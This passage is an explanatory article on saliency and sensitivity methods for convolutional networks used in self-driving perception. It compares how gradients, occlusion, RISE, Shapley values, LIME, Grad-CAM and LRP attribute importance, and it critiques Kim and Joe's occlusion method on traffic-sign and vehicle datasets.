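# Image sensitivity analysis of convolutional networks in self-driving cars: what it shows about road-scene classification and what it proves about safety

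## How a convolutional network classifies a road scene

Image sensitivity analysis is a way to find out which parts of a picture a neural network uses. An analyst changes part of the picture, runs the network again and measures how much its response changes. In research on self-driving cars, the network is often a convolutional neural network (CNN), a program that learns visual features from labelled example images, and the picture shows a road, a vehicle or a traffic sign. Engineers want to know what the network uses because it can give the right answer for a bad reason, which its test score may not reveal.

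### From pixels to a class

A greyscale crop from a car's camera, 64 pixels wide and 64 high, might show the back of a van. The computer stores it as a grid of 4,096 brightness values. *An XAI method for convolutional neural networks in self-driving cars* (Kim and Joe, 2022) uses crops of this size ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). The layer sizes in the next few paragraphs are illustrative unless a source is named.

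The first layer holds a set of filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights, say 5 by 5. The network lays the filter over the top left corner of the crop, multiplies each of the 25 weights by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and stores the result. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and does the same again. In slightly simplified notation, the formula that Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, give for this step is

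f(i, j) = σ( Σ W(m, n) · x(i + m, j + n) + b )

where x is the image, W the filter, b the bias, and the sum runs over all positions (m, n) in the filter. The function σ is a simple non-linear one; a common choice replaces every negative result with zero.

Suppose the filter has −1 in its two left columns, 0 in the middle column and +1 in its two right columns, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Over evenly lit paint, the positive and negative products cancel, so the sum is 0. Over the edge of the van, where the pixels are dark (0.1) on the left and bright (0.9) on the right, the sum is 10 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = 8. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges that go from dark to bright, left to right, anywhere in the crop.

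A 5 by 5 filter fits into a 64 by 64 crop at 60 positions across and 60 down, so its results form a 60 by 60 grid, called a feature map. A layer with 32 filters produces 32 maps. A pooling step then shrinks each map, typically by keeping only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block, which leaves 30 by 30. Pooling discards some detail about position, so a van one pixel further left gives much the same result. A second layer of 64 filters takes all 32 shrunken maps as input and produces maps of 26 by 26, which another pooling step reduces to 13 by 13. Each number in these last maps depends on a 16 by 16 pixel patch of the original crop, big enough to hold a tail light or part of a wheel.

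The 64 maps now hold 13 × 13 × 64 = 10,816 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all these numbers, reduces them to a much shorter list. The last such layer before the output is the last hidden layer, and its values form a vector, h, which has 40 entries in Kim and Joe's network. The output layer's only input is h, so two crops that produce the same h get the same classification, however different they look to a person.

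From h the output layer computes one raw score, or logit, for each class:

z = Wh + b

Here W is a new table of weights with one row per class. For a choice between "vehicle" and "non-vehicle" it has 2 rows of 40 weights, and for 43 types of traffic sign it has 43. The softmax function usually then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

With logits of 3 for "vehicle" and 1 for "non-vehicle", the probability of "vehicle" is about 0.88. Logits of 13 and 11 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. When that difference is already large, changing it barely affects the probability. If an analyst blacks out part of the van and the difference falls from 10 to 6, the probability drops only from 99.995% to 99.75%. The size of the measured effect therefore depends on whether the analyst measures the logits or the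 probability.

A training procedure sets the weights automatically, starting from random values. For each example, it compares the network's output with the correct label, calculates which small adjustment to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those adjustments. It repeats this over the whole collection of examples many times. For an image of a vehicle, its only guidance is the label "vehicle", which doesn't specify which pixels belong to the vehicle.

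Working networks follow the same plan with more filters. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes a sign classifier from the Swiss research institute IDSIA. It passes a 48 by 48 pixel image through three rounds of filtering and pooling, with 100, 150 and 250 filters, until each map measures 3 by 3. These maps feed a last hidden layer of 300 units, which leads to 43 outputs.

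### The tasks in a car, and which networks do them

Driving software commonly splits its work into perception (what is around the car), localisation (where the car is), planning (where it should go) and control (how to carry out the plan). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes these four stages. Networks that read camera images are used mainly for perception, though some produce a steering command or a path directly.

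| Task | What the network puts out |
|---|---|
| Sign classification | One logit per sign type, for an image already cropped to the sign |
| Vehicle or non-vehicle | Two logits for one crop |
| Object detection | A list of boxes in the full camera image, each with a class and a score |
| Semantic segmentation | A class for every pixel, such as road, car or sky |
| Steering | A number, such as the steering angle |
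| Planning | A path, usually as a series of future positions |

A network's output determines what an analyst can measure. For a sign classifier, the obvious choice is the logit of one class. A steering network has no classes, so the analyst has to track a steering value that can shift left or right. For a detector, the analyst must first choose which bounding box to examine. The consequences of a mistake also differ. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026), sign recognition on the road today mostly displays information for the driver, who remains responsible for acting on it.

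Ullrich and colleagues also found that most automated driving software is still modular, with AI used inside individual modules. Convolutional networks remain common in these modules, but they compete with transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, whereas a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring values. Zhao and colleagues describe convolutional and transformer networks together as the standard for sign recognition. They compared 19 models on a new collection of more than a million sign images from around the world, in 454 categories. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, classified 94.3% correctly and a plain vision transformer 92.4%. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, did best at 95.3%, but it needs between four and five times as much computation per image as ConvNeXt. MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network for low-cost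 hardware, reached 92.7% with less than a six-hundredth of CLIP's computation, which partly explains why convolutional networks are still used in vehicles.

The larger change is the move to end-to-end driving, in which one trained system turns camera images into driving actions. DoNews' *物理AI重塑智驾* (2026) reports that two-stage end-to-end systems spread widely in China in 2024 and 2025, and that single-stage systems entered cars in large numbers in 2025 and 2026, along with vision-language-action (VLA) models. *RT-VLA* (2026) defines a VLA model as an image-and-language model extended to generate actions, with language as an intermediate step in its reasoning.

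Some current end-to-end driving models still use convolutional networks. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested a training method on six end-to-end models, whose image-processing components included both vision transformers and ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. VLA models depart more clearly from convolutional networks, but they are slow. *FlashDrive* (2026) measured 717 milliseconds per step for Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA model from the chipmaker Nvidia, on a workstation graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels about 10 metres in that time. The paper's speed-ups raised the rate of a model with 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from 1.4 to 6.6 steps per second. For the newer Alpamayo 2 Super, Nvidia compresses a 34-billion-parameter model to about 2 billion for use in the car. It also runs a conventional driving system in parallel, and an arbitration layer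 chooses between the two proposed paths, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese business magazine's account of an industry summit in September.

Findings about convolutional networks therefore apply most directly to perception modules and to the image-reading part of some end-to-end systems. New experiments would be needed to show whether they also apply to VLA models.

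### The German sign benchmark

Much of the research on sign classifiers, including Kim and Joe's, uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp and colleagues built it from about 10 hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs. Driving past a sign slowly produces many more images of it than driving past quickly, so they kept exactly 30 evenly spaced images of each sign and dropped signs with fewer. They also dropped sign types with fewer than nine examples. This left 51,840 images in 43 classes, from 15 by 15 pixels up to 222 by 193, each with a narrow margin of background around the sign.

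The organisers put all 30 images of each physical sign in either the training set or the test set. If they had split the images at random, a network could have scored well by memorising individual signs, because the test set would have contained near-copies of its training images.

To measure human accuracy, the benchmark's organisers divided the 12,630 test images among 32 volunteers, who averaged 98.84%. They then gave eight people a preliminary test and had the best of them classify the entire test set. That person scored 99.22%. A committee of IDSIA's convolutional networks reached 99.46%, or roughly 68 errors against the person's 99. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014), although the organisers point out that clicking through small, blurred crops was unfamiliar to people and unlike real driving. The highest entry on the benchmark's public leaderboard, GTSRB's *Results*,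 is a convolutional network with 99.71%. Kim and Joe's network scored much lower, at 90.86%, but they tested it on images held back from the benchmark's training set, so its score is not strictly comparable with the others.

Speed limit signs, mostly at low resolution, accounted for over 70% of the best person's mistakes. More than 15% of the committee's errors came from one physical sign, a diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, in overexposed images where the yellow centre had mostly vanished. People generally have no trouble with this type because no other sign has its shape. It is plausible that the committee depended on the yellow more than a person would, but the score and the list of errors are not enough to determine whether it did.

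### Why accuracy leaves the question open

Kim and Joe illustrate the problem with a hypothetical network that labels pictures of roads. It correctly labels a picture "straight road", but it uses only the blue sky in the upper half, not the road below. It may therefore also label a picture of only blue sky "straight road".

If every straight road in a test set of 1,000 pictures lies under a blue sky, and no other picture shows a blue sky, a network that uses the road and a network that uses the sky will give the same answers and earn the same score. Only pictures that break this link, such as a straight road under cloud or a bend under blue sky, can distinguish the two networks. A feature like the sky here, which predicts the right answer in the training data for an accidental reason, is called a shortcut. Kim and Joe invented their example, but experimenters have found real networks using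 shortcuts.

GTSRB's rule about keeping each sign's images together prevents a network from inflating its score by memorising a particular sign and the tree behind it. The rule does not stop a network from relying on regularities that run through the whole collection, which was all photographed in one country in daylight. Testing on data from elsewhere is harder. Zhao and colleagues retrained their models without any images from a target region, then tested them on that region. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 94.9% on German signs and 84.6% on Polish ones. CLIP scored 97.2% on the same Polish data, so those images can be classified accurately. ResNet50's lower score on the Polish signs is good evidence that some of what it learned does not transfer well, but it does not identify the features responsible.

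One response would be to use a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree, where each branch tests a stated condition on the input and anyone can trace the path from image to answer. A convolutional network can't be read this way, because its rule is spread over what may be millions of weights, and none of the 40 numbers in Kim and Joe's last hidden layer has a predefined meaning. Kim and Joe therefore use post hoc explanation, which means applying a separate procedure to the trained network without changing it. They black out patches of the image and compare the last hidden layer before and after.

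Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Atakishiyev and colleagues use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably, while others reserve "interpretable" for models that people can understand directly. Kim and Joe write that their method makes the network transparent through "simulatability", which usually means that a person could work through the model's calculation unaided. Their method produces a picture of which patches most influenced the hidden layer, but the calculation remains as hard to follow as before. The picture is also separate from the network and can misrepresent what the network does, so finding it convincing does not show that it is accurate.

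## Ways to measure which parts of an image matter

The word "sensitivity" has several technical meanings. In much of the work on neural networks it means a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes very slightly. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used "sensitivity analysis" to mean covering part of an image and recording how the output changes. In statistics, in the tradition of Ilya Sobol and Andrea Saltelli, it usually means a share of variance. The analyst lets all the inputs vary at random and calculates

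S(i) = Var( E[f | x(i)] ) / Var(f)

which is the fraction of the variation in the output f that input x(i) accounts for by itself. This share describes a network's behaviour over a whole population of inputs, whereas a gradient or a covered patch concerns one image.

The measures below can disagree completely about the same image patch. Often none of them is faulty, and they disagree because they measure different things. In the formulas, x is the image and f is the response the analyst has chosen to measure, such as a logit, a probability or a steering value.

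### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a simple case. If a class score were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A convolutional network is far from linear, but very close to any given image a linear function approximates it:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + w · d, with w = ∂f/∂x

Here d is a small change to the image and w is the gradient. Training uses a procedure called back-propagation to work out how the output depends on each weight, and the same procedure can work out how it depends on each pixel. A colour image has three values per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest:

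M(i, j) = max over colour channels c of |w(i, j, c)|

Computing the map takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the network) and one backward pass, however many pixels there are. A high value at a pixel means that a slight change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Because the formula takes absolute values, the map doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

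The weakness of the gradient is the word "slight". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose the score for "vehicle" depends on the brightness x of a tail light, rising from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and staying at 1 for any brighter light. At x = 2, a small change in brightness doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0 and a saliency map would leave the tail light blank. Yet setting x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

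Gradient methods can also overstate an input's importance. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) consider a unit that computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.1, its output is 0.1 and its gradient is 1. A common variant of gradient saliency multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives the input a score of 10.1, although removing it would lower the output by only 0.1.

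Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients as a remedy. The analyst picks a baseline image x′, usually black, moves from it to the real image in small equal steps, and averages the gradients along the way:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂f/∂x(i) dα, taken at x′ + α(x − x′) for α from 0 to 1

In the tail light example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the light receives an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that the method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. The result depends on the baseline, so attributions computed with a black baseline show how much each pixel matters compared with black.

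### Covering a region

Occlusion makes a large change instead of a tiny one. For a region R,

Δ(R) = f(x) − f(x with R filled in)

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across test photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and "tennis ball" became the top label. This method, called occlusion, gives the tail light its full value of 1 on the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

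The method needs no access to the network's internals, but the network must run once for each position. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a 64-by-64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time across 224-by-224-pixel images. If the square stays inside the image, it has 21 positions in each direction, so each image takes 441 runs.

An occlusion map also depends on which response the analyst records. Zeiler and Fergus recorded two responses while they covered parts of a photograph of a car with a square. One was the total activity of the strongest feature map in the fifth layer, and that map responded to the text on the car. The other was the probability of the correct class, which fell most when the square covered the wheel. Saying that the network relies on the text would therefore be true of that feature map but misleading about the classification. Kim and Joe instead record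 the values of the last hidden layer.

The analyst must also choose the size of the square and what to fill it with. A small square may leave enough of a wheel visible for the network to recognise it, while a large one covers both the wheel and the road beneath it, so the analyst cannot separate their effects. No fill is neutral. A black square, for example, adds four sharp edges to the image, and the network may respond to them.

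### A patch can be needed, or enough, or neither

Suppose that a network's score for "vehicle" is f = max(a, b), where a is 1 if a van's left tail light is visible and 0 if it is covered, and b is the same for the right light. With both lights visible, f = 1. Covering only the left light gives f = max(0, 1) = 1, and covering only the right light also leaves f at 1. An occlusion map made with patches the size of one light is therefore blank over both lights, even though covering both at once lowers the score to 0.

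Shrikumar and colleagues describe a tiny network with the same pattern. Its output is in effect min(1, a + b), and at a = b = 1 the gradient is also zero for both inputs. Gradients and single-patch occlusion both fail here, so agreement between them would not show that their results are correct.

The example becomes less puzzling once one separates two claims about a region R:

- R is needed if the network's decision changes when R is covered and everything else stays visible.
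- R is enough if the decision stays the same when only R is visible and everything else is covered.

Let M be a mask that equals 1 inside R and 0 outside it, and let x₀ be a blank image of the chosen baseline value. The two test images are then

cover R: x · (1 − M) + x₀ · M

keep only R: x · M + x₀ · (1 − M)

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas to define deletion and insertion curves. The curves come from repeating the two operations on larger and larger regions, which grow in the order that a saliency map ranks the pixels.

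If a network's score for a van is f = max(a, b), where a and b are the evidence from its two tail lights, either light is enough and neither is needed, so the network still recognises a van with one broken tail light. If the score is f = min(a, b), the network misses that van because both lights are needed and neither is enough alone. A region can also be both needed and enough, for example when the numeral on a speed limit sign determines the class by itself and no other part of the sign can replace it.

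An analyst can look for backup evidence, like the second tail light, by covering patches in pairs or triples, but the number of runs grows fast. An 8 by 8 grid has 64 patches, 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. This is one reason some methods cover many patches at random.

### Random masks for classifiers and detectors

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, hides about half of the image at random, runs the network, and repeats this thousands of times. The value of a pixel p is the average response over the masks that leave p visible:

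S(p) = E[ f(x · M) | M(p) = 1 ] ≈ Σ f(x · M(k)) · M(k, p) / (N · E[M])

where M(k) is the k-th of N masks and M(k, p) its value at pixel p. To make a mask, the program draws a 7 by 7 grid, switches each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crops it at a random offset. Petsiuk and colleagues use coarse cells because a mask drawn pixel by pixel resembles static, which can swing a network's score for no good reason, and because the number of possible pixel masks is astronomically large. They used 4,000 masks per image for one network, VGG16, and 8,000 for ResNet50. Even so, some of their maps contain visible noise from the sampling.

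In one RISE example, ResNet50 identified a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, which suggested that the training data contained few black sheep.

*Explaining by Removing*, a 2020 survey of such methods, derives the same reading of the formula, that a RISE value is the mean prediction when the pixel is present, leaving aside the smoothing of the masks. The value does not measure how much the prediction falls when the pixel is removed. A patch of sky with no influence receives the network's average score under random masking, which may be well above zero, so only the differences in colour between regions of a map are informative.

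A detector needs a different f, since it returns a list of boxes that can shift, split or vanish when part of the image disappears. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solved this with D-RISE. The analyst names a target box. After each masking, the program compares every box the detector proposes with the target and keeps the score of the best match:

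score = (overlap of the boxes) × (similarity of the class probabilities) × (objectness)

Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object, and D-RISE omits this factor for detectors that don't produce it. The saliency map is the sum of all the masks, each weighted by its score. With 5,000 masks on a data-centre graphics card, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, however many boxes the analyst asked about.

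Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, applies D-RISE to pedestrians filmed from moving cars, with a simpler score:

f(x) = max over "person" boxes b of IoU(b, b₀) × s(b)

where b₀ is the original box and s(b) the detector's confidence in box b. If no such box remains, f is 0. Florez-Zela masks only a crop around the pedestrian, about three times as wide and as high as the box, because most of a full frame is background. Each map takes 2,000 masks, and the study repeats it with five different sets, which makes 10,000 detector runs per pedestrian.

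Because the score is the product of overlap and confidence, a drop in either can give the same result. If a mask leaves the box in place but cuts the confidence to 0.4, the score might be 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A mask that shifts the box until the overlap is 0.4 gives the same score if the confidence stays at 0.9. Recording the two factors separately shows which one fell, which matters when a planner relies on the box to locate a pedestrian.

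One advantage of D-RISE for driving is that the target box does not have to come from the detector. An analyst can draw a box around a pedestrian the detector missed and see which parts of the image, when hidden, bring the detector closer to finding that person. A gradient method has no output to start from in this case.

### Shapley values: dividing the credit

RISE averages over random combinations of visible regions. Shapley values do so too, but they follow a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are regions of the image, and the payoff v(S) is the network's response when only the regions in the set S are visible. With M regions in total, region i receives

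φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The formula has a simple equivalent. Start from a blank image, uncover the regions one at a time in random order, note how much each one adds to the response, and average over all possible orders.

With f = max(a, b), the two tail lights can be added in either order. The first light added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Averaging over both orders gives each light a Shapley value of 0.5, whereas single-patch occlusion gave each light 0.

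Lundberg and Lee (2017) named their version of Shapley values SHAP. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, they proved that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties: the contributions add up to the response, an absent feature receives nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. They also compared SHAP with people's judgment. In one story, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together win $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the best scorer. The Shapley division is $3, $2 and $0, and the volunteers' answers agreed more closely with SHAP than with competing methods.

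This is a good argument that Shapley values divide money fairly, but their averaging hides information that an engineer needs to predict when a network will fail. The table compares three possible networks, with both tail lights visible at the start. The RISE column gives the value of the left light minus the value of a patch with no influence, when each light is visible in half of the masks.

| Network's response | Drop when only the left light is covered | Response when only the left light is visible | Shapley value of the left light | RISE contrast of the left light |
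|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (a + b) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

One broken bulb leaves the first network's score unchanged, reduces the second's to zero and halves the third's. The Shapley values and RISE contrasts are the same for all three networks. The variance share from statistics also fails to distinguish the first two. If each light is visible half the time, independently of the other, each alone accounts for a third of the variance under both max and min, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third. Only the two plain tests, covering the light and keeping only the light, distinguish all three networks.

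Other rules divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 3, where integrated gradients assign all the credit to a, the input that limits the result, while the Shapley rule splits it equally. They call a preference for either rule "somewhat subjective".

Shapley values also depend on how the analyst divides the image. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) stress in *MorphoSHAP* that changing the units changes the players and therefore the explanation. Their own method uses connected shapes instead of square patches. In the tail-light example, suppose that a segmentation program cuts the left light into two pieces, and that the network needs both pieces to recognise it. There are now three players, and the right light receives 2/3 while each piece of the left light receives 1/6. The left light's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even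 though the van and the network are the same.

The exact calculation requires a run for every combination of regions, 2 to the power M in all. Twenty regions need about a million runs, and fifty need more than 10¹⁵. In practice, analysts take a sample of the combinations. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, fits a weighted sum of the regions to the sampled responses. A combination with k of M regions visible has the weight

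(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of M. With four regions, the weights are 0.25 for one visible region, 0.125 for two and 0.25 for three, so nearly empty and nearly complete images count most. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples.

SHAP defines the payoff as the network's average response over everything the hidden regions might plausibly contain, given the visible ones. A hidden patch of road, for example, would usually contain more road. In practice, Prabhakaran and colleagues, like many others, fill hidden regions with plain grey. This takes much less computation, but it measures a region's contribution relative to grey rather than to ordinary road.

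### LIME: a local linear fit

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) presents Kernel SHAP as one instance of a general recipe: perturb the input, record the outputs and fit a simple model to them. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is an earlier instance. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. Then it greys out random selections of them and looks for the weighted sum g that minimises

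Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z′) )² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered image and z′ the list of ones and zeros that records which superpixels are visible. The factor π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²) gives more weight to altered images at a small distance D from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The term Ω(g) keeps the explanation short, for instance by allowing only ten superpixels. The weights in g are the attributions. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took about 10 minutes.

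The choice of σ can change LIME's map considerably. For f = max(a, b), if all four combinations of the lights count equally, the best fit is g = 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b. Both lights receive 0.5, as with Shapley values, but g predicts 1.25 for the original image, where the true response is 1. If σ is very small, the fit depends almost entirely on combinations with at most one light covered. The response is 1 in all of these, so both weights shrink towards 0 and LIME reproduces the blank map of single-patch occlusion. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's settings are heuristic choices of this kind, and their theorem supplies a principled replacement.

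No method based on patches can explain a prediction that depends on a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where no set of superpixels can explain the label because the tone is everywhere. A driving network that responds to the overall darkness of a tunnel or the haze of a wet morning would pose the same problem.

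### Maps from inside the network

Occlusion, RISE, SHAP and LIME all need many runs. A second family of methods takes a shortcut through the network's internal values. Class activation mapping (CAM), from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, works for networks that average each of the last feature maps into a single number and compute the logits directly from these averages. If A(k, i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and w(c, k) the weight that connects map k to class c, the activation map is

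M(c, i, j) = Σ w(c, k) × A(k, i, j), summed over k

If one feature map responds to tail lights and has a weight of 2 for "vehicle", and another responds to leaves and has a weight of −1, a position where their values are 3 and 1 scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Up to a constant, the scores of all positions add up to the logit, so the score map breaks the logit down exactly. Computing the map takes one forward pass. But the method can't be applied directly to a network like Kim and Joe's, which has a fully connected hidden layer after its feature maps. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain standard networks to use it, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

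Grad-CAM removes this restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replace the missing weight with the average gradient of the class score over all Z positions of the feature map:

α(c, k) = (1/Z) Σ ∂y(c) / ∂A(k, i, j)

L(c, i, j) = max( 0, Σ α(c, k) × A(k, i, j) )

where y(c) is the logit. In a network that meets CAM's requirement, α is proportional to w and the two methods agree, apart from the maximum with 0. That last step discards positions that count against the class. The cost is one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and Selvaraju and colleagues found the maps for a photograph of a cat and a dog very similar to occlusion maps that took far more computation.

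Grad-CAM maps are coarse. For the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, each map is a 14 by 14 grid stretched over the whole image. The final feature maps in the IDSIA sign classifier are only 3 by 3, so Grad-CAM would divide a traffic sign into nine cells, too few to separate the digits of a speed limit. The method also works for a steering angle, since y can be any output that has a gradient. But if positive angles mean right, taking the maximum with 0 removes the regions that push the steering left, and an analyst would need a second map computed from −y to show them.

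A high value at one position in either method's map means that the last feature maps contain evidence for the class there. Each position depends on a wide area of the original image, so the evidence may come from pixels some distance away. Neither method covers any part of the image, so the map does not establish what would happen if those pixels changed.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts with the score of a class and passes it backwards layer by layer until every pixel has a share. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes the underlying principle that the shares in each layer add up to the score. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies a common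 rule to fully connected layers, R(i) = Σ R(j) × z(i, j) / (z(j) + ε · sign z(j)), summed over the units j of the next layer. Here R(i) is the share of unit i, z(i, j) is what unit i feeds into unit j, z(j) is the total that unit j receives, and ε is a constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. Positive shares support the class and negative ones oppose it. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass. According to Shrikumar and colleagues, the original rules amount to the gradient multiplied by the input, up to a scaling factor, and so also miss features where the response is flat. Later versions use different rules for different layers, so the map can depend on how engineers built the network. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP may produce different maps for two networks with identical outputs for every possible image.

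### What each result allows one to say about a road image

Suppose that a saliency map marks a patch on the back of a van. What follows depends on the method.

| Method | Runs for one image | What a high value on the patch means |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One forward, one backward | Slight changes to these pixels would change the response |
| Occlusion | One per position, e.g. 441 | Covering this patch alone lowers the response |
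| Keeping only the patch | One per patch | The patch produces the response without the rest of the image |
| RISE, D-RISE | 2,000 to 8,000 | With random parts hidden, the response is higher on average when the patch is visible |
| Shapley values | 2 to the power M, or a sample | The patch has a large share of the response, averaged over all orders of uncovering |
| LIME | About 1,000 or more | The patch has a large weight in a linear imitation of the network near this image |
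| CAM, Grad-CAM | One forward, at most one backward | The last feature maps contain evidence for the class near here |
| LRP | One forward, one backward | The propagation rule assigns this patch a large share of the score |

Of these methods, only occlusion can show that a patch is needed, and only when covering the patch lowers the response enough to change the decision. Showing that a patch is enough requires keeping it and covering the rest of the image. Either result applies only to the image and baseline value tested. With any of the methods, a blank area alone does not show that the network ignores that patch, because a second tail light, for example, may provide the same evidence as the first.

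Engineers will often choose a method based on its speed. A fleet operator who wants a map for every frame can use Grad-CAM, but 5,000 detector runs per frame would take too long. Schinagl and colleagues instead train a second network to produce saliency maps in a single pass. Most of the computation then happens during training, which has to be repeated for every new target network.

For finding shortcuts, testing whether part of an image is enough to produce a label often reveals more than testing whether that part is necessary. Kim and Joe's imaginary network labels a picture "straight road" because of the blue sky. A slightly better network might accept either a blue sky or straight lane markings. On a photograph with both, covering the sky would not change the label, so an occlusion map would not mark the sky as important. Covering everything except the sky would expose the problem in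 one run, because the network would still output "straight road".

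## Blacking out patches and comparing the last hidden layer

In a paper published in PLOS ONE in August 2022, Kim and Joe use occlusion but measure the last hidden layer instead of a class score. The method is simple and quick to run, but there is little evidence that its maps are right, and some of the gaps in that evidence would have been easy to fill.

### The algorithm

The program converts a 64 by 64 pixel image to greyscale, runs it through the trained network and stores the 40 values of the last hidden layer as a vector V. It then divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid of cells, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each of the 64 cells, it makes a copy of the image with only that cell blacked out, runs the copy through the network and stores the new vector V(n, m), where n is the cell's row and m its column.

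The hidden-layer distance for a cell is

D(n, m) = √( Σ ( V(k) − V(n, m, k) )² )

where the sum runs over the 40 units k. Finally, the program shades each cell purple over the original picture, with an opacity of

0.75 × D(n, m) / max D

where max D is the largest distance among the 64 cells of that image.

Kim and Joe write that they use Euclidean distance, but their printed formula omits the square root and gives only the sum of squares. Omitting the root changes the shading of the cells but not their ranking. For example, if three cells have Euclidean distances of 4, 2 and 1, their opacities are 75%, 37.5% and about 19%. Without the root, they are 75%, about 19% and about 5%, so the third cell almost disappears. A reader cannot tell from the paper which version produced the maps.

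Dividing by the largest distance causes a bigger problem. The darkest cell in every map has 75% opacity, whether blacking it out moved the hidden vector by 10 or by 0.01, so readers can't compare shading between images. The scaling also guarantees a patterned picture for almost any network, including an untrained one. Getting a picture every time is therefore not a sign of success, though Kim and Joe count it as an advantage that their method fails only when no change to the image affects the output. Printing the largest distance beside each map would fix both problems.

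The position of the grid also affects the results. If a digit on a sign is 8 pixels wide and straddles two cells, blacking out either half may leave enough of it for the network to recognise. Both cells would then look less important than a single cell containing the whole digit. Sliding the patch 4 pixels at a time would reduce this effect but require 225 positions instead of 64. Kim and Joe suggest a finer grid for more detail, though smaller cells also hide less.

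### Four datasets, with photographs that come in series

Kim and Joe trained the same network design on four datasets, using 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing.

| Dataset | Training images | Test images | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or non-vehicle | 5,860 | 1,465 | 2 | 0.9700 |
| Traffic signs | 31,367 | 7,842 | 43 | 0.9086 |
| Traffic signs, merged classes | 31,367 | 7,842 | 7 | 0.9945 |
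| Speed limit signs only | 10,224 | 2,556 | 8 | 0.9198 |

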